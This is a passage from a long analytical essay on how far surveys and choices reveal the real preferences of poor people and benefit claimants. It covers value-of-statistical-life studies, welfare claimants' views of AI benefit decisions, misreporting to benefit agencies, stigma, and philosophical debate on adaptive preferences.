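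Passengers in the comparison group thought helmets prevented 79% of deaths, so the 42% figure lowered the average passenger's estimate of the chance that a helmet would save their life, from 2.22% to 1.41%. It also lowered what they thought the helmet was worth by about $3. Dividing $3 by that drop of 0.0081 gives a VSL of about $370. Killeen's preferred estimate, which also accounts for how dangerous each passenger thought the taxis were, is $224, with a 95% confidence interval from $34 to $429. All these amounts are adjusted for local prices.

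That is about 5% of the passengers' annual income. IDinsight's estimate for adults, $78,577 on the same price basis, is about 350 times as high. Income differences make the gap harder to explain, because Killeen's passengers were better off than IDinsight's respondents, and VSL normally rises with income.

Killeen's method depends on what passengers said about their risk. On average they put their chance of dying on a motorcycle within five years at 3.4%, though the median answer was 0.1% and official figures suggest about 1 in 4,000. If people report large changes in risk but act on small ones, the method underestimates their VSL. Killeen got similar results after limiting extreme answers and when comparing different groups, and an estimate based on deaths per 10,000 riders came to $151. These checks are reassuring, but comparing groups would not reveal whether people exaggerated by the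 same proportion in every group. Even if passengers had overstated the change in risk tenfold, the corrected VSL would be $2,240, about a thirty-fifth of IDinsight's figure.

### Choices made with very little money

A real choice by a poor person does not cleanly measure values either. In Killeen's model,

VSL = (value of being alive − value of being dead) / value of one more dollar

The numerator of the VSL is what most people would mean by the value of a life, and the denominator depends on how badly someone needs money. If two women value their lives equally but an extra dollar matters 100 times as much to one of them, her VSL is a hundredth of the other's.

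Killeen compares the Nairobi passengers, who earned about $4,750, with travellers to an African airport, who earned around $75,000. The travellers' estimated VSL was $700,000, about 3,100 times the passengers' figure. This whole gap could arise even if both groups valued being alive equally, because the passengers needed the money more. That would require the value of an extra dollar to fall with roughly the third power of income, and Killeen cites evidence that this rate is plausible.

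Offering cash in place of a helmet meant that passengers didn't need their own money to take part, but it did not make them less poor. A man whose rent is due may take the cash and wish he could afford the helmet. His choice shows what he prefers in his present situation, not what he would choose if he were secure. After long hardship, he may also have come to expect little safety, which would be an adaptive preference.

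Real choices also depend on what people know. The 2018 pilot report describes a study that inferred a VSL of $769 for a child in rural Kenya from families' use of cleaner water. IDinsight points out that the families may not have known how much dirty water contributes to child deaths. In the pilot, IDinsight also tried auctioning mosquito nets and deworming pills, but dropped the auction because people's bids followed market prices.

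A family's need for cash is partly relevant to GiveWell's decisions. It is a good reason to give cash if the same family could receive either cash or protection from malaria. Killeen argues that GiveWell may undervalue income by orders of magnitude and that more money for cash transfers could leave recipients better off. But Killeen also warns against using VSL for treatments that prevent near-certain death, or when a rich donor is choosing which people should get a vaccine and none of them would get cash instead. Malaria charities also mainly aim to save children, and an adult's choice about a helmet doesn't show how that adult values a child's life.

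### What GiveWell did with the answers

In November 2019 GiveWell set both weights at 100, so preventing any death counted as much as doubling 100 people's consumption for a year. This roughly doubled the weight for young children. GiveWell attributed the change to the survey and to other arguments for favouring health. The change made little difference to its near-term plans for dividing money among charities.

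A year later GiveWell (2020) was more doubtful. "We don't really trust the results," it wrote, because the questions were hard, some samples were small and social desirability bias might have been strong. In the detailed figures, the values for seven- and eight-year-olds were also much higher than those for children of six or nine, and nobody could explain why.

Earlier in 2020 GiveWell had asked roughly 70 of its largest donors which ages they would save. In its new weights for different ages, the donors' answers counted for 60% and one staff member's earlier weights for 10%. The other 30% went to years of life lost, a standard health measure that GiveWell also used as a proxy for the survey in Ghana and Kenya. The new weights were 117 for a malaria death under five and 83 for one at five or over. GiveWell kept the exchange rate between lives and income that it had adopted after the Ghana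 and Kenya survey, so that survey's respondents still had some influence on the rate.

GiveWell gave the donors most of the weight mainly because their answers looked the most plausible. The donors' answers also distinguished newborns from older babies, which the survey did not. But judging answers by their plausibility allows the collector's own values to influence the result again. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* suggests that GiveWell, its client, may be "among the world's most democratic private philanthropic foundations". That description is generous, because GiveWell's formula for ages gave 70 donors more weight than 1,820 poor people.

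In January 2025 GiveWell granted IDinsight $299,083 to review newer research and try better methods. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* estimated a 70% chance that GiveWell would fund a full survey afterwards. If it did, GiveWell saw a 15% chance that the results would change its rate of exchange between lives and income by more than half.

IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports on the trials in Kenya and India. Interviewers warned some people about the usual errors in hypothetical answers and gave some people time to think. They also asked what other people would choose, and tried a scoring method called Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that prove more common than respondents predicted. None of this made answers more consistent than in 2019. About a quarter of the Kenyan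 respondents still said they would not give up saving one more child for any number of cash transfers.

The same report describes a question about family planning for a young woman who was not pregnant. Nearly everyone refused to give up her access to it for any amount of cash. The belief that no sum can equal a life does not easily explain these refusals. Some people may have thought access to family planning was a right, but refusal on this scale also suggests that the question format discourages trading. If so, the format probably also explains some of the refusals to trade lives for cash.

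IDinsight recommends returning to the 2019 question about paying for medicine and says that the similar Kenyan results have increased confidence in it. These results suggest that the answers are stable, but they would also be similar if people consistently wanted to look caring or consistently misunderstood small risks. According to IDinsight, GiveWell is preparing to ask about these preferences in further surveys and will also look at the choices people make in real life.

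## Benefit claimants asked about the system that pays them

Benefit claimants who are asked about the benefits system rely on it for rent and food money, unlike the people IDinsight interviewed, so it matters a great deal who is asking.

Governments use AI on benefit claims mainly because it is fast, but some of these systems have wrongly refused claims or accused people of fraud. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked 3,249 people in the US and the UK how many extra wrongful refusals they would accept in return for quicker decisions. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a website for paid study participants.

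In the first of three studies, 987 Americans, a fifth of them claimants, compared 36 imaginary AI systems with a public servant who would take eight weeks to decide a claim. Each AI system would be one to six weeks faster but would wrongly reject 5% to 30% more claims. For each system, participants chose a point on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). About half answered for themselves. The other claimants answered as they thought non-claimants would, and vice versa.

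The second study asked 1,462 people in the UK about Universal Credit, a benefit that about half of them received. The wait for a public servant was four weeks. The AI was up to three weeks faster but made up to 20% more wrongful rejections. This time, people who guessed the other group's views earned an extra 3p for each guess within five points of that group's average.

| | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
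| Extra wrongful rejections that cancelled out one week's gain in speed | 2.4 points | 5 points |
| Claimants' willingness to use AI, compared with non-claimants' | 5.9 points lower | 5.7 points lower |
| Non-claimants' guesses about claimants | 6.4 points too high | 4.2 points too high |
| Claimants' guesses about non-claimants | 4.8 points too low | 0.9 points too low (could be chance) |

Non-claimants seem to have assumed that claimants thought much as they did. Their guesses imply no real difference between the groups in the US and a gap of about 1.5 points in the UK, instead of 5.7. Knowing a claimant, or having claimed another benefit in the past, didn't noticeably improve the guesses.

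The gap between the groups is modest compared with the disagreement within each group. When UK participants judged an AI that was as fast and as accurate as a public servant, their answers had a standard deviation of 28.7 points. If other answers varied about as much, a typical claimant was still more willing to use AI than roughly 42% of non-claimants. But the gap matters to a government that relies on general opinion polls. Claimants made up 21% of the Americans who answered for themselves, so the overall average was about 4.7 points above the claimants' average and only 1.2 below everyone else's.

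The two groups also read slightly different questions. Claimants answering for themselves imagined applying for a benefit, while non-claimants imagined someone else in their city applying. This probably doesn't explain the gap, because when non-claimants imagined applying themselves, their answers hardly changed in the US and were only slightly lower in the UK.

In the third study, 800 Americans, half of them claimants, each chose between two AI systems 30 times. Halving the waiting time made non-claimants 19 percentage points more likely to choose a system, but claimants only 11 points more likely. Raising wrongful rejections from 30% to 45% made non-claimants 64 points less likely to choose it and claimants 58 points less likely. Across all the levels tested, claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, and accuracy about nine-tenths as much.

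This is surprising, because it is claimants who have to wait. If they had simply chosen more carelessly, both weights should have shrunk by about the same proportion. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants don't recognise, but did not ask what those things were.

### If the agency had asked

A claimant can tell academics that she dislikes AI without risking her payments. If the agency that pays her asked the same question, she might worry that opposing automated checks would make her look as if she had something to hide. If claimants overstated their support by six points for this reason, the gap between them and taxpayers would disappear, and the agency would report that the two groups agreed. But a claimant might also exaggerate her objections, hoping to keep a caseworker she trusts, so even the direction of the error is hard to predict.

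No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned benefit claimants to answer either the agency or an independent body. If answers varied as much as in the UK study, such an experiment would need only about 360 claimants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference on a single question. The agency would have to actually receive one group's answers, because otherwise the researchers would be deceiving people who may have good reason to be afraid.

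The closest experiments involve people with less at stake than benefit claimants. In the British trial with general practice patients, who would receive the questionnaire made no difference to satisfaction. Boulianne, Klofstad and Basson, in *Sponsor Prominence and Responses Patterns to an Online Survey*, studied a survey about campus transport at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Invitations came from either the transport department or the university's survey centre. The sender had no significant effect on how many people responded, but it did affect how many gave up partway through. These results concern people's willingness to answer, rather than the answers they gave.

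An independent collector would not guarantee candid answers either. In *Stigma in Welfare Programs*, Celhay (2025) links survey answers to accurate records of who received benefits. Some recipients do not report their benefits, which Celhay treats as a sign of *stigma*, the shame and disapproval attached to claiming. The results suggest that recipients worry about what other people think, although Celhay does not try to separate this from damage to their self-image. Underreporting could also affect Dong and colleagues' results, because they relied on people to say whether they were claimants. If one in ten of the self-declared non-claimants was secretly claiming, and held the same views as other claimants, the measured gap between the two groups would be a tenth too small.

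### Hidden cars and imaginary toilets

Most evidence about what claimants tell the party that pays them comes from questions about possessions, because officials can check the answers. Mexico's Oportunidades programme paid poor families about $30 a month on average, roughly 30% of a typical recipient's monthly spending, if their children attended school and the family went to health check-ups. In towns, families applied by answering a questionnaire about their homes and belongings. Officials then visited the homes of those who qualified, according to *Mexico's Oportunidades*, the Wilson Center's summary of a talk by the economists César Martinelli and Susan Parker.

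Many applicants hid things they owned. Blattman, in *On the Top Ten list of things I wish I'd thought of*, reports the economists' figures: 83% of those with a car said they had none, as did 73% of those with a phone and 53% of those with a washing machine. But some applicants claimed to have things they lacked, although this could have cost them the money. This was true of 39% of those without a toilet, 32% of those without tap water and 29% of those without a gas stove.

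Martinelli and Parker (2009), in *Deception and Misreporting in a Social Program*, argue that applicants hid their cars to qualify and claimed toilets they didn't have out of embarrassment. Most people in poor urban neighbourhoods had the items that applicants falsely claimed, so admitting to having no toilet meant admitting to being poorer than the neighbours.

A simple calculation shows how the two motives compete. Let B be the value of the benefit, q the chance that admitting to an item will cost the applicant that benefit, and e what she would give up to avoid embarrassment. Leaving aside any fear of the home visit, she hides a car if qB is greater than her discomfort at lying. She claims a toilet she doesn't have if

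e > qB

If the benefit is $360 a year, q is 0.2 and e is $50, the false claim would cost her $72 on average. That is more than e, so she tells the truth. If the benefit were $180, the claim would cost $36 on average, and she would make it. Martinelli and Parker found the same pattern in the data: larger benefits led more people to hide possessions and fewer to claim things they lacked.

The raw percentages probably overstate how often applicants hid things they owned and understate how often they claimed things they lacked, because officials visited only families who had qualified. Suppose 100 applicants own cars, and half of them admit it. If all 50 who hide their cars qualify but only ten of those who admit it do, the officials will find 60 car owners, of whom 83% lied. The true figure among all car owners who applied would be 50%. Families who falsely claimed a toilet were less likely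 to qualify, so officials were less likely to visit them and discover the false claim.

Ordinary mistakes could also account for some mismatches. In a World Bank blog post, Silverio Murillo reports that in 21.5% of couples, the husband and wife disagreed about whether they had a refrigerator. If the wives' answers are taken as true, 28% of the husbands in homes without a refrigerator said there was one. Errors on that scale could explain the 12% of Mexican applicants who claimed a refrigerator they lacked, and perhaps many of the false claims about gas stoves. They can't easily explain why false claims became rarer when benefits were larger, or why most car owners didn't report their cars.

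Officials can check whether a family has a toilet, but they can't verify an opinion that way. Suppose the programme asked these families whether $30 a month was enough. Those hoping for more would have a reason to say no, and those ashamed of struggling would have a reason to say yes. The programme would learn least about the families who most wanted to seem respectable, including some of the poorest.

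### Answers carried over to other surveys

A randomised experiment in Indonesia provides evidence that questions about eligibility affect later answers. In 2015 the government sent officials to 25 million households to decide who should receive benefits. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, had officials ask about flat-screen televisions in a random half of the provinces and about the number of rooms in the other half. The benefits formula used neither answer, but it was secret, so families could reasonably assume that every question counted.

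Six months later, a separate national survey asked households in every province about televisions. Those in provinces where the benefits census had included the question were 15% less likely to report a flat-screen set. About 11% of Indonesian households owned one, so the drop was less than two percentage points. Shops had not sold fewer televisions in those provinces, and Banerjee and colleagues calculate that at least 96% of the drop came from people reporting fewer sets rather than buying fewer.

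The agencies that allocated benefits could not see identifiable answers from this survey, but families had some reason to suspect a connection because the national statistics agency had conducted both the survey and the benefits census. The effect among families who had heard the television question may have been larger than 15%, because the benefits census covered only about 40% of the population, while the survey covered everyone. However, the questions about toilets, rooms and phone cards had no detectable effect, and the television effect had disappeared a year later.

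Many people tell the truth even when they could earn money by lying. For *Threats, Pledges, and Asset Misreporting* (2020), Prima, Feeny and colleagues worked with the Indonesian government body that develops the rules for allocating benefits. They gave 599 people, 87% of whom had received benefits, sealed envelopes of picture cards showing items such as cars, cows and gold. Participants had to list these items as if they owned them. The person who listed the fewest in each session won about $35, and everyone else received $1.40.

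In the group that received no warning or pledge, 28% left something out, compared with 20% of people warned that staff would check two desks in ten and take the fee from anyone who had lied. That difference on its own could be due to chance, but the warning also more than halved the share who left out at least half of their cards. The simple comparison probably understates the warning's effect, because the warned group had twice the proportion of men, and men left things out almost twice as often as women. Signing a pledge to be honest had little effect, and 26% of people who signed one left something out.

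Only 1.7% listed too many items, which the researchers attributed to people listing their real belongings by mistake. People have no reason to be ashamed of lacking a picture card, so the low rate fits the view that embarrassment led people in Mexico to report toilets they didn't have, although the prize for short lists also discouraged long ones.

### People who never apply

Shame can also keep people out of the data. As many as half of those eligible for US benefits do not receive them, and an agency that surveys only its claimants will not hear from these people. Lasky-Fink, Linos and Wallace (2026), in *Stigma and the Social Safety Net*, ran four studies with 11,164 people to measure how far stigma might explain why eligible people go without benefits.

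In the largest study, participants read about one benefit programme, such as food assistance or Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. They rated statements such as "I would be ashamed if I received" the benefit, and said whether they would apply. Among low-income participants, willingness to apply was 18.8 points lower for each standard deviation increase in shame about receiving the benefit. It was 12.3 points lower for each standard deviation increase in belief in unflattering stereotypes about claimants.

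These are correlations between answers in the same survey, and participants did not have to fill in an application. A person who wants to seem self-reliant may say both that she would be ashamed and that she wouldn't apply, but still apply when the rent is due. People reported more shame about claiming benefits themselves than disapproval of other claimants, and Lasky-Fink and colleagues note that demand effects may explain this. A participant may not want to sound harsh about poor people.

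People already receiving government assistance scored 0.37 standard deviations lower on shame than others. It may be that the most ashamed people don't claim, or that claiming makes people less ashamed. Either way, an agency that asks only its claimants about shame will find less of it than exists among everyone the agency is supposed to help.

In another of the studies, 4,000 people compared pairs of imaginary programmes. They attached about four to five percentage points more stigma to programmes with an income limit of $10,000 for a family of three than to those with a limit of $58,000. If this stigma affects real applications, the programmes aimed at the poorest people may also have the least representative claimants.

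### Choosing between two bad options

Even if every eligible person answered candidly, their answers could mislead an agency that had offered them poor choices. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) makes this argument about San Francisco's schools. Parents there ranked the city's 72 elementary schools, and an algorithm designed to satisfy as many of these preferences as possible assigned children to places.

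A parent without a car might rank a weak school first because it was the only one she could reach. Her ranking was sincere, but she could not use it to ask for a bus route or a better school nearby. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted good programmes in neighbourhoods that lacked them, which parents also could not request by ranking existing schools. Children from areas with the weakest schools had priority, and most of those eligible got their first choice, but many still went to under-served schools. Robertson and Salehi call the result a "facade of democracy". The school board voted in 2018 to redesign the system.

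They do not discuss consent, but their argument applies to it. A person who prefers A to B has not said that A is acceptable. Officials who announce that the public chose A are treating a comparison as consent. Secret ballots and list experiments don't solve this problem, because the respondent isn't hiding anything.

In Dong and colleagues' third study, participants had to choose between two AI systems and couldn't choose a public servant or neither. A claimant who opposed both systems would still have contributed to the finding that people tolerate some loss of accuracy in return for speed. The first two studies let people prefer a public servant, but their exchange rates between speed and accuracy are also easy to misread. UK participants gave an average of 45.4 out of 100 to an AI that matched a public servant on both, so they slightly preferred the public servant. By their exchange rate,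 an AI that was a week faster but wrongly rejected 5% more claims would also score about 45, which means that on average they would still slightly prefer the public servant.

Agencies sometimes have to choose between two imperfect systems, and knowing which one claimants dislike less is useful. Robertson and Salehi accept that such preferences can be informative, particularly when the people giving them have roughly equal power. They suggest letting families say what matters to them in a school, giving them influence over the algorithm's rules, and holding public discussions about both. A benefits agency could do the same, but claimants depend on the agency, and in a meeting with officials everyone can see who complained. Claimants would lose the protection of giving answers that can't be traced to them.

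## Preferences that have adjusted to hardship

Some people go without something for so long that they stop wanting it, or stop noticing that it is missing. They can then answer a survey honestly, even an anonymous one, and still mislead whoever reads the results. By contrast, a benefit claimant who picks the less bad of two systems may know exactly what she would rather have.

The economist Amartya Sen made a 1944 survey famous as an example of people adjusting to hardship. The year after the Bengal famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health asked people in Singur, near Calcutta, about their health. According to the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), 45.6% of the widowers rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of the widows. No widow chose "indifferent", which Sen considered the more subjective of the two words.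 Yet Indian widows tend to have especially poor nutrition and health.

Nussbaum took these percentages from Sen, who drew on the survey's report, Lal and Seal's *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949). Because the figures have been retold twice, the size of the gap is more trustworthy than the decimals. The percentages also compare only what two groups said about themselves, without comparing anyone's answer with a doctor's opinion. The claim that the widows were really in worse health rests on what researchers know about Indian widows in general.

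Widows and widowers also differ in ways unrelated to low expectations. Jensen notes in *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India* that husbands are on average about six years older than their wives and that widowers remarry more often than widows. In the 1990s, about 55% of Indian women aged 60 and over were widows, while about 15% of men that age were widowers. If the same was true in Singur, many of the men who remained widowers may have been too old or ill to remarry. That could explain part of the gap, but it hardly explains why so few widows reported poor health a year after a famine.

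The figures also don't show that the widows were sincere. A widow living on her relatives' food might have kept quiet about her health so as not to seem a burden, in which case she might have answered differently in private. Someone else may also have answered for her. Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017), in *Morbidity in India since 1944*, point out that health surveys often let one household member answer for another.

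Sen later offered broader evidence, which Srinivasan and colleagues examine. Kerala has the highest literacy rate and life expectancy of any Indian state, but also by far the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, which has poor schools and clinics, has one of the lowest rates of reported illness. Sen argues that people with more education and better medical care are better at recognising their own illnesses. Americans report even higher rates than Keralans for the same diseases.

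Comparisons between individuals show the opposite pattern. Srinivasan and colleagues describe an analysis of a 1998–99 national survey in which the odds of reporting an illness were about 1.5 times as high for people with no formal education as for the more educated. Their own analysis of a 2014 survey also found that people of lower social and economic status reported worse health. This is evidence against a simple rule that poor people report less illness, but they may still fail to report much of the illness they have. In an invented example, if 40% of uneducated people are ill and 60% of them say so, while 20% of educated people are ill and 90% of them say so, the uneducated group reports more illness (24% against 18%) but also leaves far more unreported. To measure the error, researchers would have to question and medically examine the same people, and Srinivasan and colleagues write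 that nobody has yet established how the two kinds of result are linked.

### The fox and the grapes

Sen and Nussbaum use cases like Singur to argue against judging how people are doing by their wants or their satisfaction. Applied to preference data, the argument runs:

1. People's wants shrink to fit what they can get.
2. Wants that have shrunk in this way are poor evidence of what a person values, or of what is good for her.
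3. So a collector should not take answers that express such wants at face value.

The social theorist Jon Elster introduced the term "adaptive preference". *Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1982) starts from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he can't have them, so his lack of interest can't justify keeping him away from them. But a utilitarian who judges policies by how well they satisfy people's wants would see no loss in keeping him away, since the fox doesn't want the grapes.

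People can also change their aims on purpose, which Elster calls *character planning* and does not object to. If a man who fails to get a promotion finds himself thinking that the top job isn't worth having, his preference has adapted. If he sees that he is frustrated and sets out to enjoy the free time that a less prestigious job allows, he is engaged in character planning. Adaptation happens "behind my back", usually by thinking less of what is out of reach, and tends to go too far, whereas character planning usually works by finding more to like in what is available. If the man tells himself that his bosses fear his ability, he has changed his beliefs about the situation, not his wants.

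By that standard, the Singur survey is an awkward example of adaptive preference, because it asked people about their health, not what they wanted. A widow who thought constant tiredness was normal had a mistaken belief, or a low standard for what counts as ill. To find out whether she had come to want less, the surveyors would have had to ask what treatment or food she wanted.

Elster also separates adaptation from learning. A farm labourer who moves to the city may come to prefer it. If he would prefer the country again as soon as he moved home, his wants are just following his circumstances. But if he would still prefer the city, he has probably learned something, and Elster would give his view more weight than that of someone who has tried only one of the two. Another sign of adaptation is a reversed preference between options that the change should not have affected. If the fox preferred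 raspberries to strawberries, he has no reason to switch when he gives up on grapes.

Elster's main case is the Industrial Revolution. Suppose that villagers' satisfaction averages 10 before it. Afterwards they are richer but want much more, so their satisfaction falls to 7. With their new wants, a return to village life would score 4. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction has to call industrialisation a mistake, even though the villagers would refuse to go back. Elster thinks this verdict is wrong, because their earlier contentment depended on not knowing or hoping for anything else, and gaining wants of one's own can be worth some frustration. He also cites a study of the American army in which soldiers were more frustrated about promotion in the branches where promotion was more common. Rising expectations may explain that result, or soldiers may want promotion only once it looks possible.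 Either way, satisfaction can fall as conditions improve, so a drop in tenants' satisfaction scores after repairs does not necessarily mean that the landlord did the repairs badly.

The powerful benefit when other people are content with little, but Elster doubts that the powerful can produce this contentment deliberately. He thinks people adapt because constant frustration is hard to bear. Sen (1987) agrees about the motive, writing in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* that "cutting desires to shape" can save people from serious disappointment.

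### What Sen and Nussbaum add

Elster's fox wanted the grapes before giving them up, but many of the people Sen has in mind never wanted more than they had, because they grew up without it and never learned that it was possible. Elster asks whether a person's wants are really her own, while Sen asks whether she is well off. He judges this by what she is able to do and be, such as eating properly, avoiding preventable disease, reading, and appearing in public without shame, so an underfed woman counts as deprived whether or not she complains.

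However, her deprivation alone does not establish what she values. Sen himself distinguishes a person's well-being from the goals she pursues, and someone may put her children's meals before her own and stand by that choice after any amount of reflection. Poor nutrition is good evidence that her life is going badly, but weaker evidence that her stated preference misrepresents her values.

Modest wants can also make a deprived person's situation worse. Sen treats a household as a bargain in which both sides gain by cooperating but have to divide the proceeds, and he argues that the member who attaches less value to her own well-being will get less. He gives only the direction of the effect, but a standard bargaining formula, in which the two sides choose the division that maximises the product of their gains, can illustrate it. A husband and wife divide 10 units of food and get nothing if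 they fail to agree. If each counts only their own share, and hers is w, the product is

w(10 − w)

which is largest when each gets 5. Now suppose she gives her own share a weight of 0.8 and her husband's a weight of 0.2. The product becomes

(0.8w + 0.2(10 − w))(10 − w)

and is largest when w is about 3.3. She gives up a third of her food and may tell a survey that the arrangement suits her. An agency that allocated help according to such answers would repeat the household's division on a larger scale.

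Nussbaum thinks Elster condemns too many adapted preferences. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she dropped the ambition when she found that she couldn't be. Nearly everyone gives up desires like this without planning to, and most are better off for it. She argues that a villager who has stopped hoping for political equality is different because people have a right to equality. Deciding which adapted preferences are worrying therefore requires a theory of what people are entitled to. Hers is a list of central capabilities that includes health, bodily integrity and control over one's surroundings.

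Nussbaum's best evidence that people can regain wants they lost to hardship comes from a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, where she talked to women who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they protested to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. When asked about the biggest change, they answered as if in chorus, "We are cleaner now." Nussbaum reports that they would not choose to go back.

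The women gave that answer in a group, while telling a visiting foreign scholar about a government programme, so courtesy, deference or a demand effect could each have produced it. The protests are better evidence that the women had come to want what they demanded, because protesting to the local government takes effort and may annoy officials.

### Shrunken wants or hard bargains

Some feminist philosophers doubt that deprived people's wants shrink as often as this argument assumes. In *Minds of Their Own* (2002), Uma Narayan discusses women of the Pirzada community in Delhi, who live in partial seclusion and veil themselves outdoors. They dislike the discomfort and the limits on their schooling and movement, but veiling also brings them respect, and if they refused they would lose family support and perhaps a marriage. Narayan argues that these women are bargaining, accepting things they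 don't want because nobody offers them the things they do want separately. She contrasts this with how outsiders picture them, either as dupes who accept all their community's rules or as prisoners who obey only because they must.

Serene Khader makes a related case in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a book on development work. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Khader wants to keep the term "adaptive preference" but drop the suggestion that oppressed people lack autonomy. On this account, they choose reasonably from few options, but the resulting preferences are flawed because they don't lead to a flourishing life.

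Nussbaum's own cases partly support these critics. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. Nussbaum says Vasanti always believed the abuse was bad and wanted it to stop, but lacked the idea that it violated her rights and had few ways to leave. Her case is therefore closer to a choice among bad options than to the fox's change of heart, and a survey that recorded only that she stayed would have missed what she wanted. The women in Andhra Pradesh fit the original argument better, because they did not know they were malnourished and so could not have been bargaining over it. Both adapted preferences and choices among bad options evidently occur, but neither Sen nor Nussbaum shows how often.

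A collector has good reason to care whether a woman has accepted hardship as part of a bargain or her wants have adapted to it. If she has made a bargain, she can usually tell someone she trusts what she would change, so better questions will help. They won't help if her wants have adapted, because she has no other preference to report.

### When the low expectation belongs to the observer

Elizabeth Barnes disputes the inference that a preference is poor evidence because it has adapted to hardship. Many disabled people say that they are content with their bodies and would not want a cure. Other people often dismiss this as adaptation to a condition that can't be changed. In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), Barnes replies that this dismissal is circular, because the only reason to distrust the testimony is a prior belief that disability makes life worse, and the testimony is evidence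 against that belief. The same reasoning would let a prejudiced majority discount any minority's satisfaction with itself. For example, people in a hostile town could tell a gay man who says he is glad to be gay that he is only making the best of it.

Elster's rule about experience favours Barnes. Someone who became disabled as an adult has lived both with and without a disability, unlike most of those who doubt her. A doubter can answer that she has adapted to disability as the farm labourer adapted to the city. But people who have never been disabled have also adapted to their own situation, and nobody treats their satisfaction as suspect.

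Sen can reply that hunger is different because its harm can be observed without relying on anyone's opinion. Underfed people fall ill more often and die sooner, whatever they say about their diet. This is a good reply, but it limits the argument to cases with such independent evidence. Nussbaum's list of capabilities covers more cases, but it is more vulnerable to Barnes's objection because somebody has to decide what goes on it. Nussbaum answers that the list largely matches what people want once they are informed and free from intimidation, and that their desires therefore help to justify it. If so, when a large group of well-informed disabled people report good lives, their reports should count as evidence about what belongs on the list.

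### Who gets to overrule whom

If a collector may set aside what poor people say they want, it can give them what it thinks they should want instead. *Amartya Sen as paternalist* (2011), published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, argues that Sen's discussion of adaptive preferences tends towards "a dangerous form of paternalism". Critics on the left have a similar worry. Khader, for example, objects to Western feminists who portray poor women as victims of backward cultures.

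Defenders can point out that doubting an answer doesn't require overruling the person who gave it. A clinic that doubts a widow's "I'm fine" can offer her an examination, and she can refuse. Nussbaum builds this into her theory by making capabilities the goal, so a government should make sure that women can get an education or a fair wage and let them decide whether to use the chance. She also argues that respecting people requires giving some weight to what they want. Taking answers at face value is not neutral either. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Nussbaum cites, argues that existing laws shape people's preferences, so it is circular for lawmakers to defend those laws by citing the same preferences.

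These replies work well when the collector can add an option without removing one, but less well when money is short. If a donor thinks villagers undervalue clinics and funds one instead of giving them the cash they asked for, the donor has overruled them, even though nobody has to use the clinic. Khader argues that outsiders should work out with the people concerned what a flourishing life requires. That is better than deciding for them, but villagers who need the project may defer to the charity in a discussion as they would in a survey.

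A collector may also find adaptation only in the answers it dislikes. A kiln owner could dismiss his workers' complaints by saying that they have grown used to good treatment, and Nussbaum does accept that pampered people become unusually discontented when the pampering stops. A collector could guard against this bias by committing beforehand to check the answers against other evidence, such as wages, hours or medical records, and by applying the same standard to praise and complaints.

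### Three tests at a brick kiln

To judge whether a person's preference should be taken at face value, philosophers have proposed asking whether the person would still hold it if they had better options, knew more, or were told how it arose. These tests can be applied to Nussbaum's account of Jayamma, a worker at an Indian brick kiln. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and did not promote them, but Jayamma didn't complain or protest.

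If the owner asked whether she was satisfied, she would have the usual reasons to say yes, so suppose someone she trusts asks instead. The table shows what we would expect under each of three explanations for her silence.

| Change | She has made a bargain | Her wants have adapted | She believes men should earn more |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner offers women promotion and equal pay | She accepts at once | She may hesitate until she has seen others do it | She has doubts even after trying it |
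| She learns that women at another kiln earn as much as men | She already objected in private | She may begin to object | She disapproves of the other kiln |
| She learns that people often accept low pay because protest looks hopeless | She knew that about herself | She may begin to object | She says that her reason is different |

Nussbaum's description of Jayamma supports more than one reading. Jayamma "knew that this was how things were and would be" and did not waste energy on being upset, which sounds like a sensible way to save her strength. But Nussbaum also says that Jayamma didn't think the division of labour at the kiln was bad, which sounds like adaptation. Her silence alone doesn't show which reading is right, because she could have accepted her wage without preferring it.

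The owner would learn more from making a real offer of promotion than from asking a hypothetical question, because someone who has never seen a woman promoted may be unable to imagine whether she would like it. But if Jayamma takes the job and comes to think it only fair, she may have learned something, or her wants may have adjusted to her new position as they did to the old one. Elster's test would be to take the promotion away and see whether she still wanted it, which no decent employer would do as an experiment.

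The information test has a different weakness. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a strict version, in which a desire counts as rational if it survives repeated, vivid reflection on the facts, with no appeals to authority, rewards or value-laden language. Jayamma probably knew the most relevant facts already, including what the men earned. In Nussbaum's view, she lacked the idea that she had a right to equal treatment, and Brandt's procedure could not give her that idea because it excludes moral argument. If the person asking introduces the idea, Jayamma may change her mind, but the test then measures the effect of moral argument as well as information. Nussbaum accepts this and thinks no useful version of the test can avoid it.

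*Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) gives the clearest reason for asking how a preference arose. On this account, an adaptive preference has an explanation that holds only while the person is unaware of it. The fox could not go on thinking the grapes sour if he realised that he thought so only because they were too high. Character planning does not depend on the person being unaware. If Jayamma can say, "I stopped minding because there was nothing I could do", and still not mind, her acceptance is not adaptive in Colburn's sense, though her pay is just as unfair.

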